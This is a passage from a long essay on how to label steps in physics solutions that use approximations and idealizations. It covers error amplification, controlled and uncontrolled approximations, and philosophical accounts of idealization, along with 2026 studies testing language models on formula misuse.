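Suppose a solver uses an intermediate quantity q to work out the target quantity F(q), and q is off by a small amount Δq. The answer is then off by about F′(q)Δq, where F′(q) is the slope of F at q. Dividing by F(q) gives the relative error:

ΔF/F ≈ [qF′(q)/F(q)] × (Δq/q)

The part in square brackets is the amplification factor. If F is proportional to some power of q, the factor is the exponent. For example, the volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so a 1% error in the radius becomes a 3% error in the volume.

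For question A the target quantity is the period itself. Nothing amplifies the error, and we only need to know how big it is. LibreTexts, an online library of free textbooks, gives the true period of a pendulum as a series:

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + k²/4 + 9k⁴/64 + ...)

Here k is the sine of half the release angle. At 20 degrees k is sin 10°, or 0.174, so the first correction adds 0.75% and the next about 0.01%. The true period is therefore 0.77% longer than the small-angle formula gives, 2.022 s instead of 2.007 s, and step 2 is safe for a tolerance of 1%. The largest safe release angle is about 23 degrees for that tolerance and would be about 7 degrees for a tolerance of 0.1%.

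Suppose a student times the same swing and uses the small-angle formula to find g. Solving the formula for g gives 4π²L/T², so the amplification factor is −2, where the minus sign means that a longer period gives a smaller g. The 0.77% error in the period becomes a 1.5% error in g, and the student gets 9.65 m/s² instead of 9.80. With a 1% tolerance, the small-angle approximation is therefore accurate enough for calculating this pendulum's period but not for finding g.

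In question B the error builds up with time. Each true period is 0.0154 s longer than the assumed one. That difference is too small to notice with a stopwatch, but over 65 periods it adds up to one second, or half a period. After 130.5 s the bob has completed about 64.5 cycles and is near the far end of its swing, roughly 40 degrees from the position calculated in step 5.

The amplification factor does not reveal this mistake. The bob is momentarily at rest at the end of its swing, so a very small change in the period would hardly change its position there, and F′ is zero. The formula works only if F is close to a straight line over the whole range of the error, but here the error moves the bob from one end of its swing to the other. A labeller has to count the cycles to catch the mistake.

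| Target quantity | Tolerance | Error due to step 2 | Is step 2 good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1% | 0.8% | Yes |
| g, from a measured period | 1% | 1.5% | No |
| Position after 3 assumed periods | 1 degree | 0.2 degrees | Yes |
| Position after 65 assumed periods | 1 degree | 40 degrees | No |

### When nearly equal numbers cancel

Even a tiny error can ruin an answer. In special relativity, many formulas contain the factor γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. At a hundredth of the speed of light, about 3,000 km/s, γ is 1.00005, so setting γ = 1 introduces an error of 0.005%. The object's momentum, γmv, is then off by the same 0.005%, which hardly ever matters. But its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², so the same approximation gives a kinetic energy of zero even though the object is moving.

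The amplification factor does reveal the problem in this case. With F = γ − 1, it is γ/(γ − 1), or about 20,000, which turns an error of 0.005% into one of 100%. The error grows because F subtracts two nearly equal numbers, leaving only the part of γ that the solver dropped. Rounding γ to four decimal places causes an equally large error, since it gives 1.0001 and doubles the calculated kinetic energy.

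Keeping one more term, so that γ ≈ 1 + v²/2c², fixes this. The kinetic energy is then ½mv², the formula taught at school, which is less than 0.01% too small at this speed.

A calculator check makes the small-angle step look too inaccurate for question A, but here it would mislead a labeller into accepting a wrong step. Replacing 1.00005 with 1 would pass almost any check of the line by itself, yet it makes the calculated kinetic energy zero.

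### Solutions that disappear

An approximation can also give one accurate answer but lose another. In the equation 0.01x² + x − 1 = 0, the first term has a small coefficient, and dropping it gives x = 1, close to a true solution at 0.990. But dropping it also loses the equation's other solution, near −101.

Checking the answer x = 1 doesn't reveal the lost solution. Substituting it into the dropped term gives 0.01, which is indeed small beside the other terms. At the lost solution, however, the dropped term is about 102, and the −1 is small by comparison. Dropping the −1 instead gives x = −100, which is within 1% of the lost solution.

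If x is a length, the solver loses nothing by dropping the term, because a negative length has no meaning. But if the question asks for every solution, the step is wrong, even though the line after it is nearly true.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, analyse a physical system in which the same thing happens. We can picture it as a weight on a spring in thick oil, pulled to one side and released from rest. In suitable units its displacement x obeys

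εx″ + x′ + x = 0, with x = 1 and x′ = 0 at the start,

where x′ is the velocity, x″ is the acceleration, and ε is small when the drag of the oil is strong compared with the weight's inertia. Dropping the first term leaves x′ + x = 0, and the weight creeps back as x = e^(−τ), where τ is time. If we look for solutions of the full equation in the form e^(−λτ), we get ελ² − λ + 1 = 0, a quadratic with a small first coefficient. So dropping the term loses a solution here too. The lost one dies away very quickly, but it is what allows the weight to start from rest. Without it, the weight sets off instantly at a speed of 1.

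Neglecting the inertia gives a good approximation of the displacement, with an error that shrinks in proportion to ε. For the velocity, the largest error over the whole motion is at least 1 however small ε is, because the approximate weight is already moving at the moment of release. The approximation is good for the velocity too if measurements begin a little later, after the fast part of the motion has died away. A label on the step "neglect the inertia" would therefore have to account for which quantity is measured and when.

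### Estimating what was left out

Physicists call an approximation controlled if they can estimate the error it causes, usually because it is the start of a series whose terms get smaller. The small-angle formula is controlled, since the term k²/4 accounts for nearly all of its error at 20 degrees. The formula v = gt for Norton's falling body is also controlled. The first term it leaves out is kt/2 times the term it keeps, where k is now the friction coefficient, so v = gt is accurate to 1% as long as kt is below about 0.02.

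Lu and colleagues give the example of perturbation theory in quantum mechanics, which starts from a system that physicists can solve exactly and adds a small disturbance. The standard formula is reliable only if the coupling the disturbance creates between any two states is much smaller than the difference between their energies. A solver can calculate both numbers and compare them, so a labeller has something definite to check.

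A series can mislead outside the range where its terms shrink. Nee and colleagues also study two electrons shared between two neighbouring sites, a standard small model of magnetism called the Hubbard dimer. The quantity t measures how readily an electron hops from one site to the other, and U is the energy cost of having both on the same site. The energy gap J between two of the system's states has a known exact value and a simple approximation:

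J = (√(U² + 16t²) − U)/2 ≈ 4t²/U − 16t⁴/U³ + ...

The second term of the series is 4(t/U)² times the size of the first. When t/U is 0.1, the second term is 4% of the first, and using the first term alone gives an error of 3.9%. When t/U is 0.5, the two terms cancel, and beyond that the two-term formula gives a negative gap although the true gap is positive. In a test with t/U between 0.3 and 1, adding the second term raised the median error from about 70% to about 130%. Comparing the sizes of the two terms would have exposed the problem to a labeller who assumed that the longer formula must be better.

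Some widely used approximations are uncontrolled, which means that the method itself doesn't indicate how large the error is. One example is mean-field theory, which Lu and colleagues list among the levels of approximation a physicist chooses between. The Ising model describes a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. Mean-field theory replaces the actual neighbours with their average. For a single chain, it predicts magnetism at low temperatures, when in fact there is none at any temperature above absolute zero. It puts the temperature at which magnetism disappears 76% too high on a square grid and about a third too high on a cubic grid. We know these errors because other people solved the model exactly or simulated it at length.

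Physicists use mean-field theory anyway, because it is simple and often gets the overall behaviour right. A step that relies on it isn't a mistake merely because nobody can bound its error, but a labeller can't clear it by working out the next term either. The evidence has to come from outside the solution, from how the method has done on similar systems. (The same is true of numerical rules of thumb, while approximations that make some quantity infinite raise problems of their own.)

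### Terms of the same size

A solver who keeps one small correction should normally keep every other correction of about the same size. The expression sin x − x cos x, which comes up in calculations of how small spheres scatter X-rays, shows why. For small x, the sine is about x − x³/6 and the cosine is about 1 − x²/2. If we use both, the expression comes to x³/3, which is right. If we correct the cosine but write sin x = x, we get x³/2, which is 50% too large. If we correct the sine but write cos x = 1, we get −x³/6, which has the wrong sign.

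In each failed version, one of the two replacements is more accurate than it needs to be, and a labeller who judges lines separately might give that line extra credit. The error lies in combining the two replacements, and it appears only when someone multiplies everything out and sees that both corrections contribute terms in x³.

Mixed precision can also be harmless and still give a false impression of accuracy. The k⁴ term in the pendulum's period adds about 0.013%. If the bob is a steel ball 4 cm across, the buoyancy of the air and the size of the ball each lengthen the period by about 0.008%. A solver who includes the k⁴ term and ignores the other two doesn't make the answer to question A any worse, but isn't justified in quoting the period to six digits.

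### Constant in one term and variable in another

The Boussinesq approximation, one of the most useful in the study of fluids, may seem to break the rule about equal sizes. When we heat a pan of water from below, the water at the bottom expands, becomes lighter and rises. In the equation for this motion, the density ρ multiplies the water's acceleration in the term ρa and gravity in the term ρg. The approximation treats the density as constant in ρa but lets it vary with temperature in ρg.

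The written argument looks contradictory because one step treats the density as constant and a later step treats it as changing. This step would therefore fail the loose test of inference, which the small-angle step passed.

The Boussinesq approximation is sound because the pressure in the pan cancels almost the whole weight of the water. A temperature difference of 10 °C changes the density of water by about 0.2%, and after the cancellation only that 0.2% of the weight is left to drive the flow. It can give the water an acceleration of up to about 0.02 m/s². In the term ρa, the same 0.2% changes this acceleration by only 0.2%, or 0.00004 m/s². The effect that the solver keeps is about 500 times as large as the one it drops, so the approximation obeys the rule, provided we compare the sizes of the terms *after* the cancellation.

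A solver who held the density constant everywhere to look more consistent would predict that the water never moves. That would be the same mistake as setting γ = 1 in the kinetic energy. Letting the density vary everywhere would be correct but harder, and would barely change the answer for this pan.

A labeller should check whether the approximation holds in the problem being solved, because the words "treat the density as constant except in the gravity term" could appear in both a good solution and a bad one. The approximation fails for the air around a flame, where temperature differences of hundreds of degrees change the density by a large fraction. It is also unreliable for deep layers of the atmosphere, where the density falls a great deal with height.

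### Accurate, or shown to be accurate

In all these examples we could work out the true answer and measure the approximation's error. A labeller often can't, and then has to decide how to treat a step that may well be accurate but hasn't been shown to be. Nee and colleagues' October 2026 paper explicitly separates whether a step is accurate from whether anyone has shown that it is.

One proposal is that an approximation should come with a record of the full model it replaces, the target quantities, the range of conditions, how to measure the error and how much error is acceptable. An approximation is *valid* for a target quantity if its actual error is within the tolerance. It is *certified* if someone has proved a bound on the error and that bound is within the tolerance. Every certified approximation is valid, but a valid one may not be certified, because the actual error can be within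 the tolerance even when the proven bound is far above it.

For the weight in oil, the error can be bounded without using the exact solution. Substituting the approximate solution into the full equation leaves a remainder, and the bound is a proven limit on how far that remainder and the wrong starting speed could together push the displacement off. With ε = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is 0.095, too large to certify the approximation, even though the actual error of 0.040 is acceptable. At this tolerance, the approximation is valid for ε up to about 0.065, but the bound certifies it only up to about 0.026, which leaves more than half of the valid range uncertified.

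*Hard2Verify* requires every conclusion to be deducible from earlier steps, so its annotators would presumably fail a solution that uses an accurate approximation without justifying it. That verdict has some justification, since a solver who neither knows nor checks the size of the error was lucky that it was small. But failing to show that an approximation is accurate is a different fault from using an inaccurate one, and a single "incorrect" label covers both, as "Bad" does in PRM800K.

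The two-electron example shows why the record has to name the target quantity. At t/U = 0.1, the approximation J ≈ 4t²/U for the gap is 3.9% off, within a 5% tolerance. The same approximation gives exactly 2 for the amplification factor of J with respect to t, which measures how strongly the gap responds to a change in the hopping. The true value is 1.93, and the error of 0.07 is more than the 0.05 that Nee and colleagues allow for this quantity. The formula is therefore accurate enough for the gap but not for its response to the hopping.

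They turned these ideas into a test for language models. It has 128 systems, each described in two equivalent ways, making 256 prompts split equally among four families. For the weight in oil, the model is given the mass, the spring's stiffness and the damping, and must state whether the approximate displacement is within tolerance and, separately, whether the bound guarantees it. In 16 of these prompts, the approximation is valid but the bound is too loose to prove it. For the electrons, the model must give separate verdicts on the gap and on the response, and in 22 prompts the correct verdicts differ. The other two families cover cause and effect and the choice of measurements, with questions such as what would happen if someone set a variable by hand, or which measurement would best distinguish two theories.

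The paired wording helps show whether a model is working from the physics. Changing a problem's units can't change whether an approximation is valid, so a model that changes its verdict has made a mistake. One score gives credit only if the model gets both versions entirely right.

Nee and colleagues report no results for language models. They did train small neural networks to predict the gap. The best met the tolerance for the gap on about 31% of the points in a new range of t/U, but typically met both tolerances on none. The prompts also include the approximation, the tolerance, and an explicit question about whether the approximation meets the tolerance. A model could do well on them and still never check this when it solves a problem by itself.

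### Do models notice when a formula stops working?

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested whether models notice, without being asked, that a formula doesn't apply. They collected 72 cases from atmospheric and environmental science in which a standard formula is valid only under certain conditions. One is the warming effect of carbon dioxide, which is roughly proportional to the increase in concentration if the increase is small. For a rise from 280 to 290 parts per million, the proportional formula overestimates the effect by less than 2%. For a doubling, it gives 5.35 watts per square metre instead of the correct 3.71.

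For each case, the team wrote matching problems inside and outside the regime. The standard formula had to be within 2% of the right answer inside the regime and at least 15% off outside it. This makes the test clean but leaves out errors between 2% and 15%, where a verdict would depend most on what the answer is for. Datasets that discard disputed steps probably have a similar gap.

The 16 open-model configurations tested were 13 to 57 percentage points less accurate on problems where the standard formula doesn't hold than on problems where it does. Between 32% and 69% of their wrong answers on the problems where it doesn't hold were within 2% of the formula's result, so the models had often calculated correctly with the wrong formula. Warning them that the formula didn't hold improved accuracy by at most 8.4 points, whereas giving them the right formula closed most of the gap.

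Sometimes a model recognised that the standard formula didn't apply and used it anyway. When the team asked DeepSeek V4 Flash whether the formula held, it answered "no" for 32% of the problems outside the regime and 6% of those inside, so its verdicts were somewhat informative. But its wrong answers matched the standard formula about equally often whether it had called the formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%). A labeller who reads such a solution step by step may find a true statement about the formula's limits followed by a calculation that ignores them.

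When a solution comes from one of the strongest models, a labeller who suspects an approximation should probably estimate its error before marking the step wrong, because such suspicions are more likely to be false alarms than they used to be. On 46 textbook problems altered so that the usual method fails, the frontier models that Ran and colleagues tested scored 97–99% with extended reasoning, though GPT-5.5 scored 78% without it. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which physicists rechecked six leading physics tests, also found that frontier models solve well-defined, textbook-style problems almost perfectly. Much of their apparent failure came from errors in the grading and in the tests themselves. On one test of condensed-matter physics, correcting these errors raised the score from 61.0% to 87.2%.

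A correct final answer is weak evidence that a model can identify where its formulas apply. Ran and colleagues trained two small models with a reward for correct final answers, and both became more accurate on problems outside the standard formulas' regimes. But on the cases they had learned to solve, the models became worse at stating whether the standard formula applied. The gap between how often they rejected the formula outside its regime and how often they rejected it within its regime fell by 9.5 points for one model and 15.2 for the other.

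## Can a step be sound if it rests on an assumption known to be false?

The small-angle formula is nearly true, but physicists also rely on assumptions that are far from true. Textbooks often explain why squeezing a gas raises its pressure by assuming that its molecules never collide with each other, although a molecule in ordinary air does so about seven billion times a second.

The textbooks are explaining Boyle's law. If the temperature and the amount of gas stay fixed, the pressure P is inversely proportional to the volume V, so PV stays the same. Suppose a model derives the law like this, for N molecules of mass m in a box of length L:

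1. Treat the molecules as points, so that they never collide with one another.
2. Ignore any attraction between them.
3. A molecule moving at speed u towards an end wall returns to that wall every 2L/u seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mu each time, which is an average force of mu²/L.
4. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives P = Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where ⟨u²⟩ is the average of u².
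5. At a fixed temperature ⟨u²⟩ is fixed, so PV is constant.

Step 3 depends on step 1 because a real molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre before it hits another, so it never reaches the wall uninterrupted. Yet the conclusion is very accurate. Doubling the pressure of nitrogen at room temperature from one atmosphere to two changes PV by only a few hundredths of a percent.

### Deduction from true premises

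In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature and particular facts. For example, we can explain why a copper rod grew longer by deducing it from the law that copper expands when heated and the fact that someone heated the rod. Their account requires these premises to be true.

Requiring true premises disqualifies the derivation of Boyle's law at step 1, and it would rule out a great deal of physics. Wayne argues in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that many explanations in physics depend on idealized models and so fail the standard accounts of explanation. Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, adds that idealized premises may also fail to entail the fact we want to explain. Real nitrogen doesn't keep PV exactly constant, so a derivation that ends in "PV is constant" doesn't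 quite match the measurements. Hempel and Karl Popper addressed this mismatch with what they called approximate explanation, but the premises are still false.

Labelling steps by Hempel's standard, which requires true premises, raises a further difficulty. Boyle's law is slightly false of every real gas, and valid reasoning from true premises never leads to a false conclusion. So every derivation of the exact law must contain a false line or an invalid inference, however careful the solver is. A labeller who applies the standard will mark step 1 of a textbook derivation "incorrect", and because first-error labelling stops there, the remaining steps go unjudged.

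In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues reject the reply that step 1 is nearly true in the way the small-angle formula is. Someone who says it is three o'clock at 3:01 is nearly right, but "the molecules never collide" isn't nearly right about a gas in which all of them collide constantly, even though the conclusion drawn from it is nearly true.

Rewording the step is more promising. Niiniluoto mentions reading idealized laws as conditionals, so that step 1 becomes "if the molecules never collided". Jones's *Don't Blame the Idealizations* likewise describes the ideal gas law, which includes Boyle's law, as exactly true of a gas of non-interacting points. On this reading, nothing in the solution is false. But the question was about nitrogen in a box, so the solver must now give a reason to think we can learn anything about the nitrogen from the imaginary gas.

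### Putting the collisions back

Ernan McMullin argued in a 1985 article, "Galilean Idealization", that a false assumption made to keep the mathematics manageable is legitimate if scientists can later remove it and see that the result survives. Philosophers call this removal de-idealization. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss one of McMullin's examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr ignored relativity, although the electron moves at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity to the model. His version reduces to Bohr's when the electron is slow, and it predicted small splittings in hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's version missed.

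For gases, the best-known repair is the van der Waals equation:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas in moles, T is the temperature and R is a constant. The number b represents the room the molecules take up, and a represents their attraction. Setting both to zero gives PV = nRT, which is Boyle's law when T is fixed. Steps 1 and 2 of the solution therefore amount to setting b = 0 and a = 0, and we can find out how much error each step introduces by restoring the number it removed. For nitrogen at 25 °C and one atmosphere, restoring b changes the pressure by about 0.2%. At 1,000 atmospheres the molecules are so crowded that PV is about twice its low-pressure value.

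McMullin's test therefore passes step 1 at one atmosphere and fails it at 1,000, even if the two solutions match word for word.

The van der Waals equation is itself false, since it treats molecules as hard balls. If de-idealization meant replacing a model with the complete truth, nobody could ever do it, and several philosophers have rejected the idea for that reason. Luo and Chua reply that a *less* idealized model is enough. They read McMullin as asking only for gradual improvement, which shows where a model works and where it stops working. A more accurate series for gases makes this plain:

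PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + ...

In this series, called the virial expansion, k is Boltzmann's constant, B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, and C accounts for interactions among three. The terms after the 1 shrink as the gas gets thinner, so a labeller can look up B to see how much the solution leaves out.

### One sentence, several claims

McMullin's test assumes that the solver would put the collisions back if it were easy. Michael Weisberg, in "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007), argued that scientists idealize for different purposes and that each needs its own defence. Some falsehoods are temporary, as McMullin thought. Others belong to a minimal model, which is meant to contain only the main causes of a phenomenon and would get worse if the rest were added. Scientists may also keep several incompatible models of one system, as weather forecasters do, because no single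 model serves all their purposes.

Weisberg's example of a minimal model is our step 1. He observes that low-pressure gases "behave as if there were no collisions", in a passage that Rice (2018) quotes in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. A theorist who writes that there are no collisions is saying, in effect, that they don't matter.

Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, distinguishes the claims someone can make with the same idealization. For example, an economist who assumes a country has no foreign trade might mean that trade is negligible for the purpose at hand, that the model applies only to countries with little trade, that leaving trade out makes the mathematics tractable, or that trade will be added later. None of these is the false claim that the country doesn't trade. The table applies the same four readings to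 step 1.

| What step 1 may claim | Nitrogen at 1 atmosphere | Nitrogen at 1,000 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular size and collisions hardly affect PV | True | False |
| The result applies to thin gases | True, and this gas is thin | True, but this gas is not |
| Leaving collisions out makes the mathematics manageable | True | True |
| A later step will put collisions back | False, since none does | False, since none does |

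Mäki also insists that an idealization is neither an error nor a lie, because the people who use it know that it is false and don't hide the fact. A labeller can therefore check whether a step presents a false assumption as an idealization or as a fact. "Treat the molecules as points" is an idealization, but it would be a mistake to offer "Gas molecules are points and do not collide" as information about nitrogen, even though the algebra that follows would be identical.

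On Weisberg's view, then, labeling step 1 requires first deciding what it is for. If it is read as part of a minimal model of a thin gas, it is correct as it stands, and the solver does not need to fix it later.

### Factors that make no difference

Michael Strevens has the most developed account of why such a step is harmless. In *Depth* (2011), he holds that to explain something is to describe only the causes that make a difference to whether it happens. By his test, if we delete a factor from a correct causal story and the rest still implies the phenomenon, the factor made no difference, so a false assumption about it does no harm.

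Collisions pass this test for a thin gas. When two identical molecules meet head-on, they swap velocities, so the gas carries on as if they had passed through each other. Glancing collisions are more complicated, but they also conserve momentum and energy, and at equilibrium they knock as many molecules onto any given course as off it, on average. The push on the wall is therefore the same as it would be without collisions. Strevens also suggests why a theorist would deny the collisions outright instead of just not mentioning them. We might expect billions of collisions a second to matter, and by denying them the theorist emphasizes that they don't.

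But a small effect isn't the same as no effect. Weatherson's *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem* describes Strevens's view that when an explanation sets something to zero, we should read it loosely, as we do when someone says that Brazil is triangular. "Zero" means "within some range near zero", and the range depends on what we are explaining. In Weatherson's example, four petrol stations on the same corner usually charge the same price. We can explain this by supposing that drivers learn the prices at no cost, but the same supposition would be hopeless in explaining why petrol stations put up such enormous price signs.

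On Strevens's account, "the molecules never collide" is a correct step in a derivation of Boyle's law but a badly wrong one in working out how fast the smell of perfume spreads across a room, even at the same pressure and in the same air. If molecules never collided, the perfume would cross the room in a few hundredths of a second. With collisions, it would take weeks in perfectly still air (in a real room, draughts do most of the spreading).

 

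The account has trouble even with Boyle's law. Doyle and colleagues note that a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to reach equilibrium, and that its pressure and temperature aren't well defined until it does. Step 5 relies on the temperature, so it seems to need the collisions that step 1 denies. If all the molecules started out moving lengthwise and never collided, they would never press on the side walls. Strevens could reply that Boyle's law concerns gases already at equilibrium, however they got there, and rough walls could also mix the molecules' motions. The reply works, but only because it gives a quite narrow description of what needs explaining.

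### Falsehoods worth keeping

For Strevens, the false part of a model points to a truth, which is that collisions are irrelevant. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik think falsehoods contribute more than this. Elgin calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that something can contribute to understanding without being true. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, argues that idealizations help *because* they are false. In her view, the world is complicated, and we can see a pattern such as Boyle's law only when we misdescribe the details that would hide it.

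Her best evidence is that scientists keep using idealized explanations after more accurate ones become available. They have had the van der Waals equation for about 150 years and still use the ideal gas law. This would be hard to explain if understanding always improved with accuracy.

Doyle and colleagues test the idea on the gas. They compare the derivation that assumes no interactions with one that starts from the virial expansion and lets the interaction terms shrink as the gas thins out. The virial derivation shows why interactions stop mattering, but the one that assumes no interactions is far shorter and shows more vividly that they don't matter. They call the result mixed, perhaps slightly in favour of the false assumption. They also point out that the virial derivation needs its own idealization, an infinitely large gas.

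Their more striking example treats liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting quantum particles, which is false because helium is then a liquid. The calculation nevertheless predicts that helium will change into a new state at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. Real helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 degrees. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the prediction that such a state exists was important. A labeller would have to pass the step if the question was whether a transition occurs, but fail it if the question was the exact temperature.

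Christopher Pincock, whom Potochnik discusses, argues instead that a genuine explanation contains only true propositions and that idealizations help us in some other way. Potochnik concedes that this position is tenable and objects only that it obscures what idealizations do. She also still requires the representation as a whole to be accurate.

This dispute makes little difference to a labeller, because both sides accept step 1 for a thin gas. But Potochnik and Elgin also imply that a solution doesn't deserve a better label just because it replaces step 1 with something more accurate.

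### Infinitely many molecules

A solver can also reach step 1 by taking the limit as the molecules' diameter goes to zero. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens calls building an ideal gas this way "merely showing off", because setting the size to zero gives the same result. Some other idealizations, however, seem to require a limit.

Robert Batterman thinks that certain infinite idealizations can't be removed. In *Idealization and modeling* (2009), he argues this for the breaking of droplets, where the explanation treats the liquid as continuous, although it consists of molecules. A similar argument concerns condensation. If we compress cold enough nitrogen, it turns to liquid and its volume drops abruptly. But statistical mechanics gives only smooth curves for any finite number of molecules, and a true jump appears only when the number goes to infinity.

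Norton replies that taking the limit of a property is different from describing a system at the limit. If we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a longer and longer capsule, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so the two agree. If we instead stretch the ball into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, even though the limiting shape is again the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. And if we inflate the ball evenly, the ratio approaches zero, but there is no infinite ball with that ratio, because every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from the centre.

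According to Norton, explaining condensation requires only the limit of the property as the number of molecules grows. The curve for 10²³ molecules is so steep that no experiment could distinguish it from a jump. A real jump would refute the atomic theory, since a glass of water has a finite number of molecules.

One of his examples bears on step 1. Let the number n of molecules in a box grow while their diameter d shrinks, with nd² held constant. Each molecule still collides as often as before, because the collision rate depends on nd². But the share of the box that the molecules fill depends on nd³, which approaches zero, so Boyle's law becomes more accurate. This is good support for Strevens, since it shows that the law can hold even when collisions are frequent. However, we can't shrink the molecules all the way to points. When two balls collide, the direction of the push depends on the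 plane where they touch, and two points have no such plane. The conservation laws then give four equations for six unknown velocity components, which isn't enough to determine how the molecules move after a collision.

Under Norton's distinction, step 1 is safe if it means "drop the terms that depend on molecular size", and more doubtful if the solver goes on to reason about a gas of actual points. If Batterman is right, a labeller can't mark a step wrong merely because it relies on a false assumption that nobody knows how to do without, but step 1 can be defended without that argument.

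### Can anyone judge the step by itself?

McMullin, Strevens and, for minimal models, Weisberg divide a model into an accurate part that explains and a harmless false part. Rice argues that many of the best models in science don't divide this way, because their idealizations distort nearly everything, including the causes that matter, and can't be defended one at a time.

One of Rice's examples is the lattice gas, a model physicists use to study how fluids flow. It consists of point particles on a hexagonal grid. At each time step, every particle moves to a neighbouring node in one of six directions, and particles that meet with zero total momentum turn by 60 degrees. The model reproduces many large-scale patterns of flow, even though it misdescribes a real fluid's particles, their motion and their collisions. It would therefore be odd to say that it gets the important causes right and distorts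 only the rest.

Another example concerns eider ducks, which winter on Arctic sea ice and dive for mussels. They dive most at the start and end of the period between tides, when strong currents make diving least profitable. Biologists explained this by calculating which schedule yields the most energy over a whole 372-minute tidal cycle, allowing for digestion time. Models of this type typically assume an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents, and selection pressures that never change. They are supposed to explain the behaviour by natural selection, but these false assumptions distort how selection works, so the process the models describe couldn't occur in any real population.

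Such assumptions are there, Rice argues, because the mathematics doesn't work without them. The same is true of step 1. In the derivation that Doyle and colleagues give, everything follows from a sum over all the states of the gas, called the partition function Z. If the molecules don't interact, Z splits into a separate factor for each molecule, and each factor is proportional to the volume:

Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ/N!

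where f depends only on the temperature. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with V, which gives NkT/V, and so PV = NkT. Without the assumption the derivation stalls at the sum. Every later line is about a gas that satisfies step 1, and we can't cut the step out and see what the "accurate part" implies.

Boyle's law also provides a small numerical example of Rice's problem. For nitrogen at 25 °C, compressed to about 50 atmospheres, the van der Waals equation shows that allowing for the size of the molecules raises the pressure by 8 or 9%, while allowing for their attraction lowers it by about 11%. The two corrections nearly cancel, and the measured pressure is within 1% of what the ideal gas law gives. If the tolerance is 5%, steps 1 and 2 both fail when judged separately but pass easily when judged together. A solver who corrected only step 1 would get a worse answer.

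Rice argues that a thoroughly distorted model can be justified even if its parts can't. Rice's main reason is universality, the fact that systems with very different components can show the same large-scale behaviour. A lattice gas and a real fluid are in the same universality class, so we can learn about the fluid from the lattice gas. This gives us reason to trust the model for certain patterns, but not to trust any one assumption in it.

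If Rice is right about a model, there is no basis for labelling one of its assumptions separately. A labeller who marked step 1 "correct" would be saying that the whole model works. Rice adds that scientists often introduce an idealization before they know which factors are irrelevant. This is a problem for a PRM that scores each step as it appears, because the evidence needed to score a step may not exist until the solution is finished.

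Rice's argument casts doubt only on labels for the choice of a model. It doesn't affect labels for steps 3 to 5, which are inferences within the model. A factor of two missing from step 3 would be a mistake however we justified step 1.

### What the defenders can rescue

Strevens's piecemeal approach works well for the gas. He calls an idealization simple if it sets a quantity in an accurate model to a false value, usually zero, and his examples include the forces between gas molecules. Luo and Chua accept that some assumptions are too entangled to test separately, but they give a and b as an example of assumptions that can be. The cancellation at 50 atmospheres shows only that we sometimes need to assess assumptions together. The number B in the virial expansion already combines size and attraction, so a labeller could use it to judge steps 1 and 2 together.

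The approach has more trouble with biology, as Strevens acknowledges. Chance affects which genes an animal passes on, and a detailed model of reproduction has no single number that can be changed to remove chance. Biologists remove it indirectly, by letting the population grow without limit. We can still check how much difference this makes. If a trait should reach 60% of the next generation on average, and each animal's trait is an independent draw, chance typically shifts the figure by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10 and by 1.5 points in a population of 1,000. So in a simple enough model, even the assumption of an infinite population can be tested separately. The assumptions that Rice lists for the ducks are harder to test this way, because they act together.

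Luo and Chua describe two further ways to support models whose assumptions are hard to remove. One is to find the same feature in a different and more realistic family of models. The first models of black holes were perfectly symmetrical, and physicists suspected that the singularities inside them, where the theory breaks down, came from the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise without it, using other methods rather than repairing the original models.

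The other is a record of predictions that get closer to measurement as the model improves. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rotation of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut recovered the rest by carrying the calculation one stage further. Luo and Chua describe similar progress with the Ising model of magnets, which physicists also apply to gases near the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. In the 1960s it predicted 5.2 for a quantity measured at about 4.2, only slightly closer than the 3 predicted by older theories. The agreement improved with later work, whereas Bohr's model of the atom kept producing discrepancies that no refinement could remove.

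These are good reasons to trust a model, and they answer the charge that scientists leave their idealizations unchecked, but they don't by themselves justify calling a single step correct. Luo and Chua acknowledge that comparing families of models doesn't target specific assumptions, and a record of successful predictions supports a particular assumption only if someone changed that assumption and observed the effect. We have such a test for step 1, and their account supports labelling that step "correct" for a thin gas. For many research models, their defence supports labelling only the model as a whole.

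Even in the lattice gas, though, a labeller can tell right steps from wrong ones. Earlier versions used a square grid with four directions, and the simulated fluid behaved differently along the grid lines than across them. A hexagonal grid with six directions fixed this. Real molecules move in every direction, so both assumptions are false, and comparing either one with a molecule wouldn't tell us which to accept. With the rest of the model held fixed, assuming six directions is a right step and assuming four is a wrong one.

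## How should rough estimates and rules of thumb be judged?

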